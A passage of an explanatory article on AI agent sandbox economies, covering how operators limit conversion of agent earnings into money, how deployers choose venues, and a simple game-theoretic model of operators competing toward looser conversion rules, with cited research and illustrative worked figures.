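# Venue shopping by deployers and competition among AI agent sandbox operators

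## Agent sandboxes, their operators and the conversion of earnings

A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, with some limit on how value passes between those markets and the human economy. An AI agent here is a program that carries out tasks for its owner with little supervision and can pay and charge for services. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, proposed the term "sandbox economy" in *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025). A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a supervised trial of a new product. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends such trials as a way to pilot agent economies.

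The operator is the firm or body that runs a sandbox and sets its rules. The deployer is the person or firm that puts an agent into the sandbox and owns what the agent earns. Those earnings are first held as a balance inside the sandbox, and conversion means turning that balance into ordinary money or other outside assets. When an operator restricts conversion, it makes an agent's work worth less to its deployer and limits how much trouble inside the sandbox can reach people who never took part in it.

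### Why nobody wants a sealed sandbox

Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox may be built on purpose, for instance to run experiments safely, or it may emerge as a by-product of many firms adopting agents. Permeability is how far events and value inside the sandbox can affect the human economy, and the reverse. The two dimensions are independent, so a deliberately built sandbox can still be highly permeable. In an unplanned, fully permeable sandbox, agents would simply be taking part in the existing economy. They expect something close to this by default, with a vast agent economy that arises by accident and is probably permeable.

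They reject closing the boundary altogether, although it would remove most of the danger, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, who pay and charge in ordinary currencies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the leakage problem in a follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety*. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. They favour defining, monitoring and gating every channel, with humans verifying consequential outputs such as financial transactions. They also concede that enough requests could overwhelm the humans.

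A separate currency is one possible way to control the flow of value between a sandbox and the wider economy. If agents trade in their own units, their fast transactions stay partly insulated from that economy, and value crosses only when someone exchanges the units for ordinary money. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for regulation of this exchange, and perhaps some human oversight, but does not otherwise specify its terms. It cites work on community currencies, which some towns and associations issue for local use, where the designers want either no exchange or a fairly low limit on it.

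Online game publishers faced the same choice about conversion years before operators of AI agent sandboxes did. *Virtual currency schemes* (2012), a European Central Bank (ECB) report, sorts virtual currencies by their link to ordinary money: closed schemes, schemes in which users can buy the currency but not sell it back, and schemes with exchange in both directions. World of Warcraft Gold, the currency of an online role-playing game, was closed. The game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, banned all trade in it for real money and could suspend or expel players who broke the ban. The ECB noted that a black market seemed to exist anyway, so banning conversion does not guarantee that no earnings leave a sandbox.

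### The harms expected from permeability

Spillover harm is damage from a sandbox to people outside it. Tomašev and colleagues' most developed example is a crash. In stock markets, trading algorithms already act faster than humans can respond, and many researchers blame their interaction for the "flash crash" of 2010. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, put the loss at roughly $1 trillion within 15 minutes. They argue that AI agents could cause a similar crash because many firms may run copies of the same agent, so that mistakes coincide instead of cancelling out. Such a crash would wipe out only game money in a sealed sandbox, but could cause wide financial harm in a permeable one.

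Similarly, an agent that learns to defraud other agents does no damage outside a closed sandbox, but it commits real theft once balances are worth real money. The paper also raises concerns about inequality, since early studies find that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. It ranks the displacement of human workers by agents as perhaps the most significant risk.

All of this is a forecast based on stock markets and laboratory negotiations, and no agent economy has yet been large enough to test it. The record of virtual currencies suggests that size matters as much as openness, and that an open sandbox with very little in it is mostly harmless. In 2012 the ECB judged that virtual currencies could not endanger financial stability because they had little connection with the real economy, traded in low volumes and were not widely accepted. A later ECB report, drawing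 on analysis from 2014, again tied the risks to those factors and to the volume of currency issued.

Conversion is also only one part of permeability. An operator could bar deployers from cashing out any earnings and still sell the agents' work to outside customers, with much the same effect on jobs. Conversion rules affect fraud and financial contagion more directly, because those harms depend on balances that people can treat as money.

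### Permeability as a collective property

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a "collective property" that results from human choices but that no single actor controls. To change it, people have to solve a collective action problem, in which each party does better by going its own way although all would do better by acting together. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that this difficulty is a large part of why a deliberately insulated sandbox is hard to achieve.

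In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of ice hockey helmets. A player who goes without one gains a slight edge but runs a serious risk. Many players would welcome a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet, but would not wear one alone. An operator with a strict conversion rule is in a similar position. It alone loses the deployers who go elsewhere because of the rule, while everyone gets a small share of the protection.

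Taken literally, the claim is a little too strong, because each operator controls how much value leaves its own sandbox but not the total that leaves all sandboxes. Suppose two sandboxes each hold 100 units of earnings, and each operator lets deployers convert half, so 100 units can leave in total. One operator then cuts its convertible share to a quarter. If no deployer reacts, the total falls to 75. If deployers move 60 of the 100 units to the other sandbox, the total is 10 from the strict sandbox plus 80 from its rival, or 90, which undoes most of the intended reduction. If the rival also raises its own share to 70%, the total becomes 122, more than before the first operator tightened its rule.

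The outcome depends on how many deployers move and whether the rival responds, neither of which *Virtual Agent Economies* models. It also depends on market structure, since an operator that hosted nearly all agent trade would have almost sole control over permeability, at least until its customers found a black market. The paper also recommends open standards that let agents deal with each other across platforms, to avoid "walled gardens". That aim is sensible for competition, but open standards would probably make it easier for deployers to leave a strict sandbox for a lax one.

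### What a conversion rule contains

Operators can loosen or tighten conversion in several ways, and a rule that is generous on one setting may be harsh on another. The game platform Roblox publishes an unusually complete set of conversion rules. People who build games there earn tokens called Robux and can exchange some of them for money. The case shows what an operator has to decide, but it isn't evidence of how AI agents or their deployers behave, because these earners are human.

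| Setting | What it fixes | Roblox's version in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share convertible | Which part of a balance may leave | Only Robux earned by creating things on the platform; Robux that a user bought, or made by reselling items, do not count |
| Exchange rate | Money paid per unit | $0.0038 per Robux, or $0.0054 for certain spending by US players with a verified age of 18 or over |
| Cap | The most that may leave in a given period | No more than one completed cash-out per calendar month, and none below 30,000 Robux ($114) |
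| Delay | Time from request to payment | About 10 business days the first time and 5 after that, plus the bank's own processing |
| Identity check | Who may receive the money | Legal name, tax form, verified email address, minimum age of 13 |

In September 2025 Roblox raised its standard rate by about 9%, from $0.0035 to $0.0038 per Robux, but kept the old rate for earlier balances. An operator can therefore loosen one setting without changing the others, and can limit the change to new earnings. Roblox also keeps the exclusive right to decide which Robux count as earned, and it warns creators that past approvals do not guarantee future ones. This discretion makes a rule stricter than its numerical terms alone would, because creators cannot be sure of being paid.

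For an agent sandbox, the three numerical settings combine simply. Let *E* be what an agent earns in a month, in the sandbox's own units, *s* the share that its deployer may convert, *r* the exchange rate and *C* the monthly cap in money. The most the deployer can take out that month is then

*P* = min(*s* × *r* × *E*, *C*).

The formula omits the delay and the identity check, which also affect what *P* is worth. Money that arrives in six weeks is worth less than money today, and a deployer who cannot or will not pass the check gets nothing.

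### From a task to a bank account

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper deploys an agent to reconcile invoices in a sandbox that uses credits as its currency. Another agent hires it, and the fee stays in escrow until the work is done. Marketplaces of this kind now exist. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes one from the crypto exchange OKX that uses escrow contracts for complex work and instant payment per call for standard services.

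By the end of the month the agent has earned 40,000 credits. The operator lets deployers convert half of them at one cent each, up to $150 a month. Half the balance is 20,000 credits, worth $200, so the bookkeeper can take out $150 now and has to leave 5,000 credits for a later month. The agent can spend the remaining 20,000 only inside the sandbox, on computing time or other agents' services.

The operator pays out the $150 in a stablecoin, a crypto token designed to hold a steady value against an ordinary currency. To get dollars, the bookkeeper needs an off-ramp, a service such as a bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer that converts the tokens. The payments company Crossmint verifies the user's identity once, saves their bank details, then converts the tokens and pays the bank account. With the exchange Coinbase, an app sends over the user's tokens, and Coinbase converts them into ordinary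 money and deposits it. Circle issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, and its *How-to* for withdrawals explains how customers redeem USDC for a transfer to a linked bank account and how to handle a transfer that the bank sends back.

So the money passes two checks, run by different parties. The sandbox operator limits how much may leave, and the off-ramp decides whether a given person may receive it. Some marketplaces seem to do without the operator's check. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that OKX's technology lets agents hold wallets and pay in stablecoins. An agent paid in stablecoins already holds an asset from outside the marketplace, so the off-ramp becomes the main check.

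The bookkeeper's claim to the money also assumes that the law treats a deployer as the owner of its agent's earnings. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. The law could require every agent to have a registered human or firm that answers for its actions, which fits this assumption. Alternatively, it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, able to hold assets and be sued in their own names. An agent that kept its own money might have little reason to cash out. *Distributional AGI Safety* takes the registration approach and requires agents to have a verified legal owner before they can enter the market.

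The sums involved are still tiny. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, measured payments over x402, the most widely used of four new standards for agent payments. Under x402, a server answers a request with a price, the buyer's software resends the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary settles the payment on a blockchain. No human approves the payment. Hodge counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each, with 99.6% of the value in USDC. Removing self-payments and other suspicious flows left $25.6 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from AI agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million in about 16 months. Hodge acknowledges that the test may miss agents that pay one service the same price repeatedly, but even a large correction would leave the total very small.

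### If one operator tightens its rule

Suppose the bookkeeper's operator cuts the convertible share from a half to a quarter because it is worried about fraud. The same month's work now yields $100 instead of $150. A rival sandbox that lets deployers convert 80%, up to $500, would pay $320, so the bookkeeper's deployer might move it there. Choosing a platform or jurisdiction because its rules are lenient is called venue shopping. If enough deployers do it, the strict operator loses the business its rule was meant to protect from fraud.

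The rival might keep its rule and enjoy the new business, or loosen further to attract more. If operators loosen in turn until all of them are more open than they would jointly choose, the result is a race toward openness. Even the level they would jointly choose may be too open for everyone else, since operators do not bear all of the spillover harm. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger among agents, where careful ones may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take computing power and time. They suggest safety certificates that command a higher price as a counterweight. Whether strictness could earn a sandbox operator a similar premium is an open question.

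No published study appears to examine sandbox operators competing on conversion, and so little agent money is in circulation that there would not be much to observe. For now, the evidence has to come from economic theory and from older markets where customers could choose whose rules to follow.

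## How a deployer chooses where to run its agents

A payout of $320 a month beats one of $100, but the bookkeeper with the invoice agent would be unwise to move it on those two numbers alone. The lax sandbox may have fewer customers, and its operator may refuse withdrawals or go bust. Credits that have to stay in the strict sandbox still have some value if the bookkeeper buys computing time there anyway. Moving may also mean giving up a good record with customers. A small formula puts these considerations together:

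*R* = *qE*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*u*] − *S*

*R* is the deployer's return from running an agent on a platform for a month. *E* is what the deployer expects the agent to earn there, in money at the operator's exchange rate. *c* is the share of those earnings that can be withdrawn after any cap. The bookkeeper earned $400 and could withdraw $150, so *c* was 0.375. The rest of the earnings stay on the platform, where each unit is worth *u* to the deployer. *u* is 0 if there is nothing useful to buy, and 1 if the deployer would otherwise have paid cash for the same things. *q* is the chance that the operator honours balances. *S* is the switching cost, which is zero for a deployer that stays.

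This formula and the figures below are illustrations. No published study supplies the formula, and nobody has estimated its terms for a real agent market. It omits spillover harm because the deployer doesn't pay for that harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar gap in the decision to use agents at all: when checking an agent's work costs more than the firm will spend, the firm rationally accepts the risk and leaves the wider economy exposed to the worst outcomes.

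### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent would earn 100 a month on a strict platform, where 30% of earnings are convertible and the operator is 99% likely to honour balances. On an open platform it would earn 80, but 90% of earnings are convertible and the operator is 80% likely to honour balances.

| Case | Return on the strict platform | Return on the open platform, before switching cost | Deployer's choice |
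|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted credits are worthless (*u* = 0) | 29.7 | 57.6 | Moves if *S* is below 27.9 |
| Unconverted credits are worth half their face value (*u* = 0.5) | 64.35 | 60.8 | Stays |
| *u* = 0, and the open platform's *q* falls to 0.4 | 29.7 | 28.8 | Stays |

In the top row, the deployer gives up a fifth of its earnings, accepts a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, and still almost doubles its return. But if *u*, the value of unconverted credits, is more than about 44% of face value, the strict platform gives the higher return even if moving is free. With *u* at zero, the open platform loses its advantage when *q* drops below about 0.41.

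Raising the convertible share by ten percentage points on the strict platform adds 9.9 to the return if leftover credits are worthless, but only 4.95 if they are worth half. Conversion terms therefore matter most to deployers that have no use for the credits. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) suggests tying some agent currencies to shared computing resources. A software firm that buys a lot of computing would then have a *u* close to 1 and little reason to leave a strict sandbox. The bookkeeper needs a limited amount of computing time, so *u* would fall as the balance grew.

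Time also matters, because the deployer pays the switching cost once but collects the gain every month. An advantage of 27.9 a month comes to about 335 over a year, so a deployer that expects stable terms would move even at a switching cost of 300. However, the formula leaves out risk aversion, which could keep a deployer from moving. A business that could not survive losing a month's earnings would want much more than a slightly higher average return before trusting an operator with a *q* of 0.8. It could reduce the risk by withdrawing often and leaving little on the platform.

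### Why agents are more mobile than firms

A firm that moves its operations has to relocate or replace its staff and premises. An agent is a program, and *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying software costs nothing. A deployer can start a copy on the open platform and shut down the original only once the copy has found work. The move need not interrupt earnings and is easy to reverse.

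A deployer has less to rewrite when adapting the copy if both platforms support the same protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to use tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives them a common way to message each other.

Identity is harder to copy, since customers care about what a particular agent has done. Tomašev and colleagues propose decentralised identifiers, which an agent or its owner controls without a central authority and can use on any platform. Verifiable credentials would supply the track record. A marketplace would sign a statement, for instance that an agent has completed its transactions successfully. The agent would keep the statement, and a future customer would check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace. An agent with a good record in a strict sandbox could then show that record to customers in an open one.

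### What keeps an agent where it is

Without credentials of that kind, the agent has to start again with no reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that brings in future work. Its value depends on how good the ratings are and how much evidence supports them, because a perfect score from a handful of customers attracts less business than the same score from hundreds. In the model, an agent can serve its customers honestly, or cheat them once, lose its reputation and restart from a worse position. Restarting has a direct cost, and the agent also loses the business that its old reputation would have brought. Rebuilding demand can therefore be slow and expensive even when a new identity is nearly free.

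An honest deployer whose agent's ratings do not transfer bears the same two costs, which make up much of *S*. The model also suggests a danger in making moves cheap. A good reputation attracts larger jobs, which give the agent more to steal. The prospect of future work normally discourages theft, but a deployer that has decided to leave no longer needs its reputation and might steal before it goes.

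Reputation may do little today to keep agents from switching venues. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording customer feedback on blockchains. They collected all the registrations and reviews on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Among 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one chain had almost no relation to scores on the other (a correlation of 0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. For 28 agents on both Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

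A deployer can't take these reputations to another platform, but it loses little by abandoning them because it can buy a new record for pennies. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as coordinated fake accounts. An ERC-8004 identity is also a transferable token, so a deployer could in principle sell an established identity when it leaves a platform, or buy one when it joins another. If review systems improve, reputation will become a bigger reason not to switch.

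According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. This identity would be harder to move than a name and a score, because a new platform would have to grant some parts again, notably the permissions.

Customers also give deployers a reason to stay on a platform, and the formula includes them through *E*. An agent that reconciles invoices earns nothing on a platform full of trading bots. The three chains already differ in the kinds of agents they list. Of the BNB Smart Chain agents with a usable description, 91% advertised trading functions, while Base had most of the agents offering specific services such as data analysis and developer tools. Deployers wrote these descriptions, many of them copied from a template, and few of the agents seem to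 work. Only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the chain, had a valid file listing at least one service.

Finally, the deployer may not own the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which the user controls and can take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent is easy to set up and has better access to the platform's data and tools, but it is less portable and may steer users toward choices that benefit the platform. The distinction comes from shopping and similar services, but it also applies to agents that earn money. A bookkeeper who rents a sandbox operator's agent cannot copy it, so moving elsewhere would mean configuring a new agent and teaching it the same clients' habits.

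Platforms can slow down or refuse outside agents, so bringing one's own agent does not guarantee entry. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne cites a March 2026 court order that temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon. Amazon already had customers, whereas an open sandbox trying to attract deployers would have little reason to turn their agents away. Such refusals therefore probably do more to keep agents out of established platforms than to stop them from leaving strict ones. Shahidi told LaMontagne that user-controlled and platform-provided agents are both technically feasible, and that firms and regulators will decide which prevails.

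### Running agents on several platforms

Because copying an agent costs nothing, a deployer can run agents on several platforms at once, which is called multi-homing. If leftover credits are worthless, moving the agent to the open platform pays only if the switching cost is below 27.9, because the deployer gives up 29.7 on the strict platform. Adding a second copy pays whenever setting it up and running it costs less than the full 57.6 gained on the open platform. The entry cost is also lower, since the original agent keeps its customers and reputation.

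Multi-homing also makes operators that might not pay out more attractive. When the open platform's *q* was 0.4, the deployer stayed on the strict platform, because it offered an expected 29.7 and the open platform only 28.8. A deployer that can use both would gain by adding the open platform if running a copy there costs less than 28.8. Deployers would therefore still use an operator with a poor reputation for paying out, though they would be reluctant to rely on it.

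These sums assume that the second copy finds new customers. If both copies serve the same ones, the gain shrinks. Running two copies also takes twice the computing power, and a deployer short of it would gradually shift it toward the venue with the better return. It might earn just enough credits in the strict sandbox to cover what it buys there and do the rest of its work on the open platform. The strict operator would then see activity decline without any deployer closing an account.

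Few deployers appear to have spread a recognisable agent across platforms so far, even though software is easy to copy. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on the three chains, of which 629, or 0.4%, declared that the agent was also registered on another main network. The count relies on voluntary, unverified declarations, so it misses deployers that register separate identities without linking them. It also provides no evidence about conversion, because a blockchain is not a sandbox with a limit on withdrawals.

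### Selling a balance across the boundary

Multi-homing gives deployers another way around a strict conversion rule. Suppose two deployers both run agents on both platforms. The first has earned 100 credits on the strict platform, can convert 30, and has no use for the remaining 70. The second wants computing time in the strict sandbox and holds a balance on the open platform.

On the strict platform, the first deployer's agent pays the second deployer's agent 70 credits for a worthless report. On the open platform, the second deployer's agent pays the first's 42 credits for an equally worthless report. The first deployer can convert 90% of those 42 credits, with an 80% chance of being paid, so they are worth about 30.2. With the 29.7 from the ordinary conversion, it gets 59.9, slightly more than the 57.6 it would have earned by moving its work to the open platform. The second deployer gets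 70 credits' worth of computing at a 40% discount.

An operator cannot simply ban payments between agents, because the agents are there to pay each other. It could instead search the market's transactions for circular payments and other signs of collusion, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend in *Distributional AGI Safety*. But in this trade the strict operator sees money going in only one direction, for what looks like a purchase, because the return payment is made on another operator's platform.

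Public records would not necessarily help. Xiong and colleagues could cleanly match x402 payments to registered agents only if the payment was direct and a single agent had declared the receiving wallet. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 led to one shared escrow contract, which did not show who finally received the money. An operator knows more about its own accounts than outside researchers do, but it would still need the other operator's records.

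There seems to be no documented case of such a trade between agent sandboxes, though the black market in World of Warcraft gold makes it plausible that one would develop. The strict rule would still reduce what the deployer gets, to 30 for credits with a face value of 70, so it would act as a tax on conversion rather than a limit. How much value can leave the strict sandbox would then depend partly on the most open platform its deployers can reach, and on how many other people want strict credits.

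### Open standards and strict sandboxes

The open standards that Tomašev and colleagues recommend against walled gardens are in tension with their wish for insulated sandboxes, because such standards make a strict sandbox easier to leave. In the worked example, if leftover credits are worth half their face value, the deployer prefers the strict platform by 64.35 to 60.8, partly because it has better customers. If open standards let an agent on either platform serve customers on both, the agent can earn 100 wherever it runs. The open platform's return then rises to 76, and the deployer leaves the strict platform if switching costs less than 11.65. Portable credentials would also reduce that cost. Once agents can reach the same customers from any platform, the deployer's choice depends more on conversion terms and the operator's reliability.

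The same standards help a strict operator that starts with the smaller market. If its agents could earn only 80 and the open platform's agents 100, the returns would be about 51.5 and 76. Access to all customers would raise the strict platform's return to 64.35 and cut the gap by more than half. Closing the platforms off from each other would keep deployers in lax sandboxes as firmly as in strict ones, so it would protect whichever operators already have the customers, whatever their conversion rules.

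Portable identity has mixed effects as well, and the two papers by this group describe different versions of it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, the agent or its owner controls the identifier, and one suggested type is meant for disposable agents that carry out temporary tasks. A deployer could carry its good credentials to a new platform and leave a bad history behind. *Distributional AGI Safety* instead ties a persistent identifier to the legal owner in a central market directory, even for agents that other agents help to create. If every platform used such identities, an honest deployer could move easily. In the terms used by Gatta and colleagues, cheating would cost more, because a dishonest deployer would take its record along and could not easily start afresh.

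Credentials may also transfer more easily from strict platforms to lax ones than the other way. Customers have good reason to trust a record from a platform with tougher checks than their own, but less reason to trust one from a laxer platform, and deployers may shop for issuers that sign readily. Deployers would then find it easier to leave a strict sandbox than to enter one. Xiong and colleagues make a related argument that, for the chains they studied, reputation should become reliable on each chain, and identities verifiable across chains, before scores move between them, because otherwise manipulation on the weakest chain would spread to the others.

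The conflict is therefore real, but it affects some parts of the proposal more than others. Common formats for messages and for finding other agents make competition easier and do not themselves transfer any balance. An identity tied to a legal owner makes moving easier, but it also lets operators recognise the same deployer on different platforms. Open payment between sandboxes weakens a strict conversion rule the most, because it makes the trade in worthless reports quick and safe. Tomašev and colleagues ask for standards that let agents transact securely across platforms, but they do not say whether sandbox balances should be able to cross too. An operator that cares about conversion would want to settle that question before adopting the standard.

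### An experiment with agents that compare platforms

A July 2026 experiment comes closest to observing agents that choose among platforms. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers whose agents put one request to several competing platforms. They built the requests from real Amazon reviews in three product categories. For each shopper, they held back one item that the real customer had rated highly. The agent did not know which item this was. In the standard set-up, six platforms each offered one product with a sales pitch, the agent ranked three of the offers, and a simulated shopper bought one or declined. Language models played every part. The main comparison covered 1,200 shopping episodes per category.

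The held-back item was among the candidates in about a fifth of episodes when the shopper had to enter one randomly chosen platform first, and in nearly nine tenths when the agent asked all six. Shoppers bought it 4.2 to 4.8 times as often when the agent asked all six. Much of this follows from the simulation's design, in which most products were available on only one or two platforms and a platform that stocked the item usually put it forward. Those settings alone imply that the item would be among the candidates in 20% and 87% of episodes, respectively.

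Adding platforms helped only up to a point. Going from six to 24 made the held-back item about 8 percentage points more likely to be among the candidates, but purchases of it fell by about 13 points because more offers competed for three places. A third of the platforms oversold with confident, one-sidedly positive pitches, and these took 73% to 78% of the top positions. When each agent kept a record of whether a platform's earlier claims had matched the shopper's experience after a purchase, the oversellers' share dropped to between 36% and 41%, and the held-back item sold more often.

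None of this measures a response to conversion terms, because the agents in the experiment spend money on a shopper's behalf and never earn, hold or convert a balance. There is also no switching cost, since an agent can ask another platform for free and gives up nothing by doing so. The researchers assigned each platform its style of pitch in advance, so the platforms could not escalate in response to one another.

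The finding on overselling suggests a problem for deployers that let software choose a sandbox. An operator can truthfully advertise a high *c* and be vague about *q*, and an agent without records of past payouts might rank it first. Records would help less here than they did with shopping. In the experiment, an agent learned about a platform only after buying from it, and it kept at most ten recent results for each one. Ten successful withdrawals are much weaker evidence about an operator than ten disappointing products are about a seller, because an operator may pay every small request on time until the month when it cannot pay anyone.

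## How operators respond by loosening conversion rules

An operator that lets deployers convert more of their earnings gains business in two ways. Through the creation effect, some deployers that had kept out of sandboxes start running agents because the work now pays, and existing ones run more. Through the diversion effect, other deployers move their agents over from a rival. The operator charges the same fee on both, so it has no reason to care where new business came from. The source does matter to operators as a group, because any agent one operator gains by diversion is lost by another.

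The game below separates the two effects. Like the deployer's formula, it is an invented illustration.

### A game between operators

Each operator chooses an openness *p* between 0, which means no conversion, and 1, which means unrestricted conversion. This one number stands in for all the settings of a conversion rule, which is only one part of what Tomašev and colleagues call permeability. The operator's volume of business is

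*v* = 1 + *gp* + *b*(*p* − *a*)

where *a* is the average openness of its rivals, *g* is the creation effect and *b* the diversion effect. If every sandbox is sealed, each operator has a volume of 1. Its profit is

*mv* − (*k*/2)*p*²

*m* is the fee on each unit of business, and *k* is the cost of openness that the operator bears, such as fraud losses it has to cover and staff to check withdrawals. The cost rises with the square of *p* because letting known deployers withdraw small sums carries little risk, while letting anyone withdraw everything carries a lot.

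A small increase in openness brings in *m*(*g* + *b*) in fees for each unit of *p* and costs *kp*. An operator acting alone loosens until the two are equal, at

*p* = *m*(*g* + *b*)/*k*

This result does not depend on how open the operator's rivals are. Their openness affects how much business the operator has, but not what it gains by loosening its rules a little further, so the operator can choose without guessing what anyone else will do.

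If the operators choose together and all loosen by the same amount, *p* − *a* stays at zero and nobody diverts anything. Extra openness then brings in only *mg*, and the joint choice is

*p* = *mg*/*k*

With *m* = *k* = 1, *g* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, operators choose 0.8 when each acts alone and would choose 0.2 if they decided jointly. The table gives one operator's profit when it has a single rival.

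| | Rival chooses 0.2 | Rival chooses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Operator chooses 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

An operator that loosens alone has a volume of 1.52: the original 1, 0.16 from creation and 0.36 taken from the rival. Its openness costs 0.32, so it keeps 1.20. Choosing 0.8 earns an operator 0.18 more than choosing 0.2 whatever the rival does, so both choose 0.8 and earn 0.84 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. Both operators would earn more, 1.00 each, even if they banned conversion altogether.

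If *b* rises to 0.8, operators acting alone choose full openness and earn 0.70 each, while the joint choice stays at 0.2. The formula does not depend on the number of operators, though in practice more operators would give deployers more places to go and so probably raise *b*. The table also assumes that operators choose only once. Operators that face each other every month could threaten to loosen if a rival does, which might keep both at 0.2.

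### Creation and diversion

The size of *b* depends on the deployers. A deployer that values leftover credits at half their face value gains half as much from a looser conversion rule as one that has no use for them. If deployers' switching costs are spread evenly, half as many will move for half the gain. Cutting *b* from 0.6 to 0.3 in this way would lower the operators' independent choice from 0.8 to 0.5. Portable reputations would raise it again.

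Very different markets can produce the same openness. If the two effects are swapped, so that *g* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, operators acting alone still choose an openness of 0.8.

| | Mostly diversion (*g* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6) | Mostly creation (*g* = 0.6, *b* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness if operators choose alone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Openness if they choose jointly | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Profit each, choosing alone | 0.84 | 1.16 |
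| Profit each, choosing jointly | 1.02 | 1.18 |

The race leaves each operator 0.02 worse off in the creation market, which is hardly worth an agreement, and 0.18 worse off in the diversion market. An observer who sees only loose conversion rules and one operator's growth after loosening cannot tell which market this is. When an operator in the diversion market moves alone from 0.2 to 0.8, its volume rises by 0.48, but three quarters of that comes from the rival. Without the rival's figures, the observer could mistake the increase for strong demand for conversion.

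Tax economists use the same cancellation. Agrawal (2024), in *Limits to Competition*, models governments that compete for income, profits or shopping that people can shift between jurisdictions at a cost. What one government gains from shifting another loses, so shifting drops out of their combined revenue. The model fixes the total amount of economic activity, which is like setting *g* to zero. If *g* were zero, operators acting jointly would choose no conversion, and any openness would result from competition. Tomašev and colleagues' view that a fully sealed sandbox is useless implies that *g* is well above zero.

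### Harm to outsiders and gains to deployers

So far nobody in the game has counted spillover harm. Let each operator's openness cause (*e*/2)*p*² of it, with *e* = 1, so that outsiders bear as much of the cost as the operator. The joint choice that counts this harm is

*p* = *mg*/(*k* + *e*)

or 0.1 in the diversion market. An agreement among operators gets them only to 0.2, because it stops them taking business from each other but gives them no reason to consider outsiders.

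In the diversion market, though, the agreement still cuts the harm from each sandbox from 0.32 to 0.02, and lowering openness further to 0.1 would save only another 0.015. In the creation market, operators that agree settle at 0.6, and the harm falls only from 0.32 to 0.18. It would fall to 0.045 if they counted the harm when choosing how open to be. An agreement is therefore a poor substitute for making operators pay for the damage where openness brings in mostly new business.

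These sums leave out the deployers, who own the money that conversion releases. If a full unit of openness is worth *w* to the deployers on a platform, the best choice for everyone combined becomes (*mg* + *w*)/(*k* + *e*). In the diversion market, this is 0.2 when *w* is 0.2, which happens to match the operators' agreement. When *w* is 1.4, it is 0.8, which matches the outcome of the race. Whenever *w* is above 0.8, the race produces a better overall result than the agreement, which then looks like an ordinary cartel that holds down what its customers receive.

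A *w* of 0.8 is not large. One unit in the game is the fee income of a sealed sandbox, so if the fee is 5% of what agents are paid, their pay comes to about 20 units. Making that pay 4% more valuable to deployers would be enough to produce a *w* of 0.8. But the harm could also be well above the assumed figure, because the balances that a fraudulent agent can steal are part of the same 20 units. The total should also exclude the gains of deployers whose agents did the stealing. Whether the race is bad overall depends on *w* and the harm, and nobody has measured either.

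Legal scholars had a similar argument about pollution. Swire's *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996) begins with two states that each set environmental standards at the ideal level, say seven on a ten-point scale. One loosens its standards to attract factories, the other follows, and both end up at four, with the same number of factories as before and dirtier air. Richard Revesz, a law professor, argued that such competition should turn out well. A state's own residents breathe the added pollution, so the state will stop loosening its standards when the extra wages no longer make up for it.

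Revesz relied on an economic model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. Swire objected to the model's assumptions that no pollution crosses state borders, that officials can measure costs and benefits perfectly, and that they do what their citizens want. Swire also distinguishes whether competition makes rules laxer from whether laxer rules are worse. Revesz expected competition to make rules laxer and thought laxer rules were desirable.

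Revesz's defence does not carry over well to sandboxes, because spillover harm falls on people other than the operator and its customers. An operator also sees within weeks that deployers are leaving, but may not learn for a year what a loose withdrawal rule costs in fraud. In the game, an operator that notices only half of *k* goes straight to full openness.

### Why small operators undercut large ones

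The operators in the game are all the same size, but real operators will differ in size. OKX runs its agent marketplace alongside a crypto exchange. An updated appendix to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes newer sites, such as ClawGig and Dotblack, that emerged in early 2026 in a market where entry is cheap for agents and verification is limited.

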